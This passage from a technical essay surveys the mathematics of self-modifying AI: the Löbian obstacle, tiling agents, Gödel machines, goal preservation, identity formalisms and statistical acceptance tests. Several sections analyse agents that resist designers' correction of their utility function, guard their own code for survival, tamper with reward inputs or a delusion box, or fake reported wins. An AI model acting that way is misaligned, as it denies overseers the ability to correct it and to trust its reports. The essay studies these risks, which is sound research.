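By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or Prov(L) → φ. Suppose that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent statement Prov(L) → φ.
2. If T proves L, it also proves Prov(L), by the third fact.
3. Combining these, if T proves L, it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves Prov(L) → Prov(φ).
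4. Since T also proves Prov(φ) → φ, it proves Prov(L) → φ.
5. This last statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By the first fact, T proves Prov(L).
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

If T contains the trust principle for every statement, then it contains Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that any given rewrite is an improvement. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the 0 = 1 case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an agent judging its successor is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

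Restricting the principle to the statements an agent cares about doesn't help. Suppose T trusts itself only about statements of the form "action a is at least as good as the fallback". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that statement for every action, which is true only if the fallback is the worst action available. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle either, because the theorem also has a version for proofs of bounded length, given in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences.

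Löb's theorem can create trust in some cases. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. For two copies of FairBot, let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each copy finds it and cooperates, so Prov(φ) → φ follows from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, φ is then provable, so both copies cooperate. This works because a proof of cooperation causes the programs to cooperate, whereas a proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge safe. An agent that has to rely on its successor's theorems about bridges therefore gains nothing from this kind of trust.

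### Trust in a weaker system

A system can consistently trust a weaker one. Let T₀ be an ordinary system for mathematics. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and let T₃ add it for T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can then approve a chain of three successors:

| Agent | System it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
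| First successor | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None by this argument |

Each generation uses a weaker system than the one before. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, for example, but T₀ doesn't. The third successor can still act on proofs about ordinary actions, but it can't approve a fourth in this way, even if the only change is a faster memory. Starting from a stronger system allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number. Fallenstein and Soares start from T₇, which allows seven rewrites, and call the solution unsatisfying.

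Running out of levels may matter less than this suggests for a machine with a limited life. In the model, even an agent that leaves itself unchanged has to justify its next version, so it could use up a level at every step. A machine that takes a billion steps per second takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps in a century. Its designers could start it with T₁₀¹⁹, since 10¹⁹ is easy to write down. However, they would have to believe that this much stronger system is sound, and the machine still couldn't approve a successor as strong as itself.

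### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show why an agent shouldn't just assume that its future versions reason correctly. An agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait.

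The agent waits, then goes through the same reasoning at the next step and waits again, so the button never gets pressed. This is the *procrastination paradox*. In the formal version, pressing the button is the fallback action, and the agent uses Prov(φ) → φ to get from "my next version will have a proof" to "the button will get pressed". Each version's only reason to believe that the button will get pressed is its reliance on the next version.

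If the agent uses standard set theory instead of a self-trusting system, it can't complete this argument. It correctly presses the button, but it also rejects successors that are obviously safe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two opposite failures. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that does so without a reason tends to be consistent but can put off a task forever. A solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to allow safe rewrites without allowing endless delay.

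### Trust without a countdown

Fallenstein found one way to avoid the countdown, using an infinite series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, that have only true theorems and in which each system trusts the next. An agent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, and so on. But the trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, P(t) holds", where a finite calculation can check P(t) for each t. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if a computer could simulate the environment. "Someone eventually presses the button" doesn't, because there is no single time at which it could turn out to be false. The series therefore doesn't support the argument for waiting.

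Some comparisons of long-term reward also fit this form. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all later rewards can add at most 1/1,024 in total. An agent can therefore state "this plan is at least as good as the fallback" as the claim that, after every finite period, the plan's rewards so far plus the most that could still come are at least the fallback's rewards so far. This requires computable rewards and weights, and it excludes goals that put no limit on how much the distant future matters.

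*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced the Löbian obstacle as a problem for AI. A *tiling* agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One of the paper's constructions, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the number of remaining levels with a symbol, κ. The agent's proofs have to work whatever number κ stands for. Approving a successor reduces κ by one, but since κ was never given a specific value, the successor can use the same rule as its parent. However, the agent can then prove only that an action will achieve the goal relative to κ, not that it will achieve the goal without qualification.

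*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a similar idea in HOL4, a program for developing proofs in higher-order logic. It places a copy of the logic inside itself. The outer logic can prove "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ" on the assumption that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size so large that standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove one exists. The inner logic can't use the same assumption, so this trust extends only one generation.

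A series of assumptions can extend this trust further. One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. C(t) means, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v). Given that such a proof exists, it follows in the outer logic that C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). This conclusion assumes one more cardinal than the proof did, but each update also leaves one fewer to cover, which offsets the increase. For instance, the original system is safe for three updates if its successor is safe for two, the next for one and the last for none. These four claims assume C(3), C(2), C(1) and C(0) respectively.

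This covers any number of updates, and each version can use the same replacement rule. But the guarantee holds for every t only if C(t) is true for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar derive that condition from an even stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal. Set theorists commonly study that assumption, but no test of the operating system could confirm it.

They also describe a simpler design that avoids most of this. Every version keeps the same proof checker and replacement mechanism, and each update comes with a proof that it's safe until the next replacement. The designers have to prove the checker sound only once. In the theorem prover Milawa, users can even replace the entire checker, for example with a faster one, provided they prove that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could already prove.

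### Acting on less than truth

Weaver changes the conclusion the agent has to reach. In Weaver's system, a statement is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "φ is assertible" from φ but has no general rule for inferring φ from "φ is assertible", and it doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Under these restrictions, it can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if φ permits an action, so does "φ is assertible". The machine with the assistant can now act on the assistant's report without checking the proof.

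This is safe if the axioms of the underlying system are true. The extended system then proves no false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency alone isn't enough. Adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if arithmetic is, but Weaver's extension of that system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible.

Approving a successor's future actions is harder than accepting one report. Weaver gives each agent in the chain a number and lets it act if it can prove that the goal is assertible to that degree. Degree 2, for example, means "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Each agent's number is one higher than its successor's, so an agent and three successors could use 3, 2, 1 and 0. An infinite chain would need an endless descending sequence of whole numbers, which does not exist,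 so Weaver uses symbols with no definite values. He calls this approach nonstandard and doubts that a standard solution is possible. A more modest option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which limits what the machine can rewrite.

Probabilities offer another way to weaken trust. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a *logical inductor*, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these probabilities while risking only a limited loss. If the inductor's probability for a statement φ lies clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, it becomes almost certain of this, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. It also has a form of self-trust, in that its present probability for φ, conditional on its later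 probability being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9.

This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. But the guarantees apply only in the long run and only to the inductor's own later beliefs, not to a successor of a different design or to the choice of actions. Using probabilities doesn't automatically prevent the procrastination paradox either. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it arises in almost the same form in an earlier probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues.

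### Tiling results from 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance. They study *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before seeing its current situation.

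An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any behaviour it could reach by self-modification is also available as an ordinary plan. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because every choice comes from a single calculation, so no version of the agent has to trust another.

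UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, which is more realistic but can cause coordination failures. In one example, an agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice and chooses again. It knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to the other choice being green, green has an expected value of 10q dollars and red 5(1 − q). It therefore chooses red when q is below 1/3, although two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to use UDT 1.1.

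Demski and colleagues' main theorem therefore assumes that these failures don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, that the act of modification itself carries no reward or penalty, and that the agent knows which decision rule it uses. The most demanding assumption is that the agent already values its future best action as highly as it would if it knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they acknowledge that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. Under all these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict its own later choices. They present their results as mathematical sketches and hope to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be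 almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for commitments.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a much weaker requirement. Its self-modifying program needs only approximate trust in a successor, and only over the limited period that the program can simulate. The program therefore doesn't have to prove its own soundness, but there is no assurance about what the successor does after that period.

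### How much of this applies to a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle applies directly to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true theorems, so it can't make any rewrite whose value depends on those theorems. They also argue that the machine can't prove the target theorem, which states that switching now is better than continuing to search. Because it can't prove its own axioms consistent, it can't rule out that it will later find a contradiction, use it to "prove" a target theorem for some arbitrary program, and by luck install the best possible program.

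This second argument doesn't rule out every rewrite, because the machine can sometimes prove an upper bound on the reward it could earn by waiting. Suppose a machine with a life of 1,000 cycles has reached cycle 200. Its axioms state that rewards are never negative and never exceed 1 unit every 2 cycles, apart from a bonus of 500 units for pulling a lever before cycle 210. The current solver won't pull the lever, and the searcher can't finish checking another proof before then. If the machine doesn't switch now, it can earn at most 800/2 = 400 more units, whatever it proves or installs later. If it switches to a switchprog that pulls the lever, it earns at least 500. The machine can prove both bounds by tracing its own code for ten cycles, without assuming that its axioms are consistent.

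A provable speed-up of the whole program also avoids the obstacle, because if the axioms contained a contradiction, the faster version would make the same mistakes as the original. The global optimality theorem is unaffected too, because people prove it by assuming the machine's axioms are sound, and the machine doesn't have to prove that assumption itself. The obstacle reduces the number of useful rewrites a Gödel machine can make, but it doesn't make the permitted ones wrong.

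The blocked rewrites still matter for recursive self-improvement. A better proof searcher is valuable mainly because it finds theorems the old one would have missed, and the machine has to assume those theorems are true to show that acting on them is beneficial. Designers could let the machine improve its searcher by adding a rule like Milawa's, which allows it to install any searcher that provably accepts no new theorems. But the designers would then be vouching for the axioms, and the rule wouldn't guarantee that the new searcher earns more reward.

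### A stronger system at every step

A Gödel machine can replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from them. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) consider this too restrictive for open-ended intelligence. They propose a series of formal systems, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, each settling some question that the previous one couldn't. A successor must be consistent, contain basic arithmetic, have axioms that a program can list, and be able to describe its predecessor's proofs.

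The new axioms come from unfinished proofs. Suppose a program checks a finite table for errors and also searches for a contradiction in F₀. It sounds an alarm if it finds either. F₀ tries to prove that the alarm will never sound, and reduces the question to two statements:

- b₁: F₀ never proves a contradiction.
- b₂: The table contains no errors.

F₀ can settle b₂ by checking the table. If F₀'s axioms are true, it can neither prove nor disprove b₁. Hegelich and colleagues show that when a system can't settle a question, any such reduction leaves at least one statement that the system also can't settle. Adding that statement as an axiom gives one consistent successor, and adding its negation gives another.

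The system can't always tell whether a statement is impossible to settle or just needs a longer search. If b₂ is true but F₀ hasn't finished checking the table, adding the negation of b₂ produces an inconsistent successor. Hegelich and colleagues accept that no algorithm can reliably tell these cases apart and that F₀ can't certify a successor's consistency. They rely on later reasoning, consistency checks and practical evaluation to remove bad candidates.

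The alarm example shows that these checks can miss a serious error. Let F₁ be F₀ plus b₁, and let G₁ be F₀ plus the negation of b₁. If F₀'s axioms are true, both successors are consistent and both settle the question. But G₁ proves that the alarm will eventually sound, which is false if the table is correct. An agent that uses G₁ could approve a plan to start an important task when the alarm sounds, and would then wait forever, like the agent with the button. Reasoning in G₁ will never produce a contradiction, and no observation will refute the claim that the alarm will sound, because it could still sound later.

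Choosing the true statement each time doesn't solve the problem of trust. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ each add the axiom that the previous system is consistent, F₃ can confirm that F₂ is consistent, and F₂ can confirm the same of F₁. But F₀ has to approve F₁ before any of these systems exists. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) makes the related point that no system in a growing series can fully establish the trust principle for itself. Preferring b₁ to its negation therefore requires a reason from outside F₀, such as the designers' belief that its axioms are true.

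## Will a self-modifying agent keep its goals?

A successor that proves only true theorems can still use them to pursue a different goal. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will try to prevent this by protecting their utility functions. Suppose an agent that values books considers an edit that would make it value burning them. It predicts that it would burn books after the edit. Its current utility function gives that future a low score, so it rejects the edit.

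The argument applies to any utility function, including a mistaken one. If a fault had already made the agent want to burn books, the agent would reject an edit that would correct this goal.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's talk about the paper, describes three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. The third exception is deterrence. Suppose a rival can steal 10 units from an agent, and the agent would lose 3 more by retaliating. Retaliating after the theft would only increase the loss, so the agent won't do it, and a rival who knows this will steal. If the agent edits its utility function to value retaliation at 5 units and shows the rival the result, the threat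 becomes credible and the agent keeps its 10 units, which makes the edit worthwhile by its original utility function.

### Three ways to value a future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that Omohundro's conclusion depends on how the agent calculates value. At each step, an agent in the paper's model acts on the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later utility by a factor γ, also between 0 and 1, so utility k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

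Let h′ be the history after the next step. The agent now has the policy π and the utility function u, and an action would install π_new and u_new. V is the value of all later steps, calculated by the same rule. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of valuing the action, where E means the expected value:

- *Hedonistic*: E[u_new(h′) + γV(h′, π)]. The agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
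- *Ignorant*: E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]. The agent scores everything with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, whatever it installs.
- *Realistic*: E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π_new)]. The agent also uses its present utility function throughout, but it predicts what the new policy will do.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a utility of 0.8 for each step it spends sorting parcels and 0 for each idle step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. While it sorts the next parcel, it can install a utility function that always equals 1. Its successor would then value all actions equally. Suppose the successor would idle.

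| Robot | Value of switching | Value of not switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 8 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 8 | Doesn't switch |

Switching is worth 0.8 under the original utility function, because the robot sorts one more parcel and then stops. Only the realistic robot calculates this value correctly.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. A policy that always installs the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, since it earns the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent calculates the same value whatever it installs, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function.

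The proof of the third theorem works one step at a time. Suppose an optimal agent installed a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the bad choice would lower the expected value of installing the successor. Keeping the present policy would have been better, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chose optimally. The same reasoning then applies to the successor.

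A realistic agent can still modify itself, for example by installing a faster program that makes equally good choices. It could even replace its utility function with the constant function if it knew that its successor would keep sorting parcels. The theorem therefore implies that the agent will preserve its behaviour, but that it will preserve its stored utility function only as far as its behaviour depends on it.

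### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for realistic agents needs several assumptions:

- The initial policy is exactly optimal.
- The agent knows how each modification will change its later choices.
- Utilities and beliefs are *modification-independent*. The agent's score and its next observation may depend on what it does in the world, but not on which code it runs.
- Utility at each step has fixed limits, and the agent discounts later steps.
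- Nobody else changes the agent's policy or utility function.

The model also lets the agent make almost any modification at any time. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches.

An agent that keeps its utility function might still tamper with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program whose utility is the reward it receives through a text interface. Because of a bug, the program can type a command that sets its utility function to 1. A realistic program wouldn't type that command, because it would then play worse and receive less reward. But it might alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

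Keeping the original goal can also be a problem. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they planned for the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to become one that doesn't learn.

### Agents that cripple or deceive themselves

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, study a world that can read an agent's code, which breaks the assumption of modification independence. Their *Simpleton Gambit* offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). An agent that maximises utility accepts. If the gambit gives the warehouse robot 1 per step forever, accepting is worth 10 and refusing is worth 8. If a false offer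 would give nothing, the robot accepts when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the offer is real. The robot makes this choice using its original utility function, so an agent can keep its goal and still give up its intelligence.

In the companion paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau add a *delusion box*, a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses and that the agent can reprogram. They then let both the agent and the world change the agent's code. They compare four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

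| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box | What it does when its code can also change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal in its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum | Guards its code so that the reward stays at the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations | Finds a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
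| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a predictable stream | Guards its code, but the box blinds it to threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Avoids relying on it | Guards its code so that it can keep learning |

The reinforcement-learning agent will start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start by the time it is two-thirds sure. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world.

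Ring and Orseau compare these agents with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its original code is running and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent has set its box to give the maximum reward of 1, and the only other program it could become is a simpleton that sets the reward to 0. The agent's reward is then 1 exactly when its original code is running, so an optimal agent behaves like the survival agent. It protects its code and its goal but has no reason to do the task its designers gave it. In this example, the box changes only the reward signal, so the agent can still watch for threats.

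These results rest on informal arguments and special cases, but Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine wouldn't stop the agent from using the box either. If the utility function counts the reward signal, a proof that using the box increases utility is correct. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what happens in the world, such as games won, instead of by a register that counts wins.

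### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an *ε-optimiser*, an agent whose choices cost it at most ε in discounted future utility. They prove that if such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards is at most

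min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so the agent is still an ε-optimiser at step 1 as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε. This means δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

Suppose the warehouse robot is an ε-optimiser with ε = 0.1. It sorts parcels for 42 steps and then hands over to a successor that idles forever. The table gives the loss from each step onwards, in units of utility at that step.

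| Step | Largest loss the theorem allows | The robot's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 22 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 43 | 8.35 | 8 |

The plan's value at step 1 is within 0.1 of the best possible value, 8, but at step 43 the robot has lost everything it could have earned from then on. Heavier discounting speeds this up, and with γ = 0.5 the bound reaches its maximum by step 6.

People who care only about the discounted total at step 1 lose at most 0.1. But designers may have chosen the discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. If they care as much about step 43 as about step 1, the robot has not done what they wanted.

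Errors in the agent's knowledge don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 from any step onwards. If instead its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most 1.65. Such an agent never installs a successor that it considers worse, so later versions act on the same slightly wrong knowledge. Tětek and colleagues find the same for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

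These results limit what the 2016 theorem guarantees. Setting ε to 0 gives essentially the same theorem, but for any larger ε the guarantee weakens over time until it rules nothing out. Telling the agent about its own errors may not help, because its reasoning about them can contain errors too. However, this is a worst case, and the paper doesn't show that typical agents deteriorate so quickly. The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves also assumes that those agents stay within ε of the best choice in every situation. A fixed program instructed to idle from step 43 would break this assumption and do just as much harm.

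### Revising the criterion

In Omohundro's three exceptions, the agent uses its old utility function to decide whether to adopt the new one. It is harder to say whether the new function is better in itself. Suppose the old function values the future at 8 without the revision and 3 with it, while the new function gives 2 and 9. Each function gives a higher score to the future in which the agent uses that function. Adding the scores doesn't settle which future is better, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. The totals are 10 without the revision and 12 with it, which favours the change. Doubling the old function's scores leaves all its preferences the same, but the totals become 18 and 15, which favours no change. Adding the scores therefore requires a third criterion to set the relative weight of the two functions.

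This is Koch's evaluative lock again. A definite judgement needs a criterion that stays fixed while the judgement is made. Asking whether the third criterion is right requires a fourth, and so on. According to research Perrier cites, a working Gödel machine would need either an endless series of evaluators or one that its designers declare fixed.

A criterion that stays fixed for one judgement can change before the next, and many small revisions can add up to a large change. In the spam filter example, losing a legitimate message added 10 penalty points and delivering spam added 1, so version B beat version A by 29 points to 82. Suppose the filter may revise the 10-point penalty by up to 20 per cent at a time. After ten cuts of 20 per cent, each within the limit, the penalty is about 1.07 points. Version A now beats B by 10.6 points to 20.1, although it loses eight times as many legitimate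 messages. If the limit had been 20 per cent of the original penalty in total, the penalty could not have fallen below 8 points, and B would still be ahead.

Another approach is to keep the utility function fixed but make its scores depend on evidence. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a utility function can take the whole history into account, so designers could write one that scores outcomes by what users turn out to want, judging by everything they have said. The agent would then value the same outcome differently as it learned more, without changing its utility function, so it would not need to stop learning to protect its goal. But the designers would have to specify in advance what counts as evidence, and the agent would protect any mistake they made. It might also have a reason to influence what users say.

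### Does the same system survive?

In Perrier's basic test, a system keeps its identity if an update U commutes with a projector Π, which picks out the property that makes it count as the same system. Perrier adds two operators to cover systems that can also rewrite the tests that identify them. D represents the tests a system uses to tell its features apart, and R represents its description of itself.

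A system has *unconditional identity* if some non-trivial Π commutes with U, D and R. Otherwise, its identity is *supplemental*, meaning it depends on someone's choice of what to treat as fixed. Perrier mainly studies systems that can change their own tests and that use those tests to describe themselves. In these systems, U and D don't commute, and R is built from D.

Perrier proves two results about them. First, UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. Unless these terms cancel out, describing the system and then updating it gives a different result from updating it first. Second, any Π that commutes with both U and D also commutes with UD − DU, because Π can move past U and D one at a time: UDΠ = UΠD = ΠUD, and likewise for DU.

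The second result only narrows the choice of Π, as Perrier acknowledges. But the paper goes on to conclude that these systems have only supplemental identity. A system with two bits is a counterexample:

- U flips both bits, so 00 becomes 11 and 01 becomes 10.
- D keeps any state whose first bit is 0 and replaces any other state with the zero vector.
- R is the same as D.

Starting from 00, testing and then updating gives 11. Updating first also gives 11, but the test then replaces 11 with the zero vector. U and D therefore meet Perrier's requirement that they not commute. Let Π keep the states in which the two bits are equal and replace the others with the zero vector. Flipping both bits never changes whether they are equal, and the test doesn't change any state that it keeps. Π therefore commutes with U, D and R, so the system has unconditional identity by Perrier's definition.

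A weaker claim is correct. For randomly chosen U and D, usually no non-trivial Π commutes with both. But engineers can design updates to preserve a particular property. Perrier argues that if an update leaves unchanged whatever secures the system's identity, the system isn't fully modifying itself. In the example, however, the update changes every bit and preserves only a relation between the bits.

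Perrier also compares these systems to a larger-scale version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but the algebra doesn't support the comparison. In Perrier's model of the liar, the contradiction appears when two operators commute, whereas the self-modifying system has trouble because two different operators do not commute.

In practice, the first result means that a system has to rerun its tests after an update, just as an operator needs fresh evidence after a change. The two-bit system passes its test in state 00 and fails it after the update, so a self-description from before an update may be wrong afterwards.

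The counterexample also shows a weakness in the definition. Few people would say that a system remains the same agent because two of its bits are still equal. We can use the formalism to check whether a chosen property survives, but not to decide which property matters. If the property that matters is acting well by the original utility function, a realistic agent can replace all of its code and still count as the same agent, provided that its choices are exactly optimal and the theorem's other assumptions hold.

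## What replaces proof when improvement can only be measured?

The shop can run the old and new versions of its assistant on test questions and keep the new one if it scores higher, instead of trying to prove that the edit is an improvement. But part of any score is luck, because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and 100 test questions are only a sample of what customers ask.

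Suppose a useless edit changes the result on 10 of the 100 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The new version then has a 38 per cent chance of scoring higher. If the shop tries ten such edits, scoring both versions afresh each time, it installs almost four of them on average and has a 99 per cent chance of installing at least one. The margin of 0.02 mentioned earlier, which requires at least three extra correct answers, lowers the chance for a single edit to 17 per cent, but the chance of installing at least one of the ten is still 85 per cent.

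Harmful edits can also be accepted. If each of the 10 changes has a 60 per cent chance of being a loss, the edit loses two correct answers on average. It still has a 17 per cent chance of scoring higher, which would be enough for acceptance without the margin.

### How false acceptances accumulate

Shawn (2026) measured the effect in small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, in *PACE: Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents*. (Ling and colleagues' system of the same name is unrelated.) The models answered maths and science questions, and each round another model proposed one edit to their prompt. A "greedy" rule tested every edit on the same small set of problems and kept any that raised the score. Shawn then checked each accepted edit on a larger set that the rule did not use.

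When the models sampled their answers at random and no real improvement was available, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72 and 100 per cent of those edits brought no gain on the larger set, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. Shawn compares the agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports the ones that look significant.

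Shawn proposes running a statistical test on each candidate, with at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting one that is no better. The test accepted almost nothing in these runs. In a second experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a large, real improvement. The greedy rule made about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42 per cent were false, while the test accepted only the removal. With a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, the greedy rule gained 18 points and the more cautious test gained 14.

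Limiting the chance of accepting a useless candidate in each decision doesn't keep that chance low over a whole run. If 100 useless candidates each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, five pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 per cent. Also, once the test problems are reused, they are no longer an independent test.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues address both difficulties with Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM), which they released in October 2025 and have since revised. SGM replaces the proof of a target theorem with statistical evidence, and limits the chance of even one false acceptance over the system's whole life. Its basic quantities are:

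U(s) = E[r(s, Z)], μₖ = U(cₖ) − U(sₖ), Hₖ: μₖ ≤ 0

- Z is a randomly drawn task, and r(s, Z) is the score of system s on it, between 0 and 1.
- U(s) is the average score of s over all tasks, which nobody can observe directly.
- sₖ is the incumbent and cₖ the candidate at the kth confirmation attempt.
- μₖ is the candidate's true gain.
- Hₖ is the hypothesis that the candidate is no better. Accepting a candidate when Hₖ is true is a false acceptance, even if the candidate does no harm.

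SGM separates the search for candidates from the evidence for accepting them:

1. The proposer looks for promising edits, using development data as often as it likes.
2. The system selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It gives the attempt a number, k, and reserves an error level, αₖ, before it sees any confirmation results.
4. It scores both versions on freshly drawn tasks and installs the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
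5. It records the outcome. A failed attempt still uses up its number and its error level.

Freezing the candidate first prevents the confirmation tasks from influencing it. The levels must sum to at most δ, the total error budget. One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 0.05, the first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum never exceeds 0.05, however many attempts there are.

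The *trajectory theorem* states that the chance of one or more false acceptances is at most δ. The proof takes one line:

P(any false acceptance) ≤ Σ P(Hₖ is true and cₖ passes) ≤ Σ E[αₖ] ≤ δ

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The second uses the validity of each test, and the third uses the budget. The attempts don't have to be independent, so each candidate can depend on everything that happened before. If the utility function stays the same and only accepted candidates replace the incumbent, then U never falls during the run, with probability at least 1 − δ.

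### Evidence as a bet

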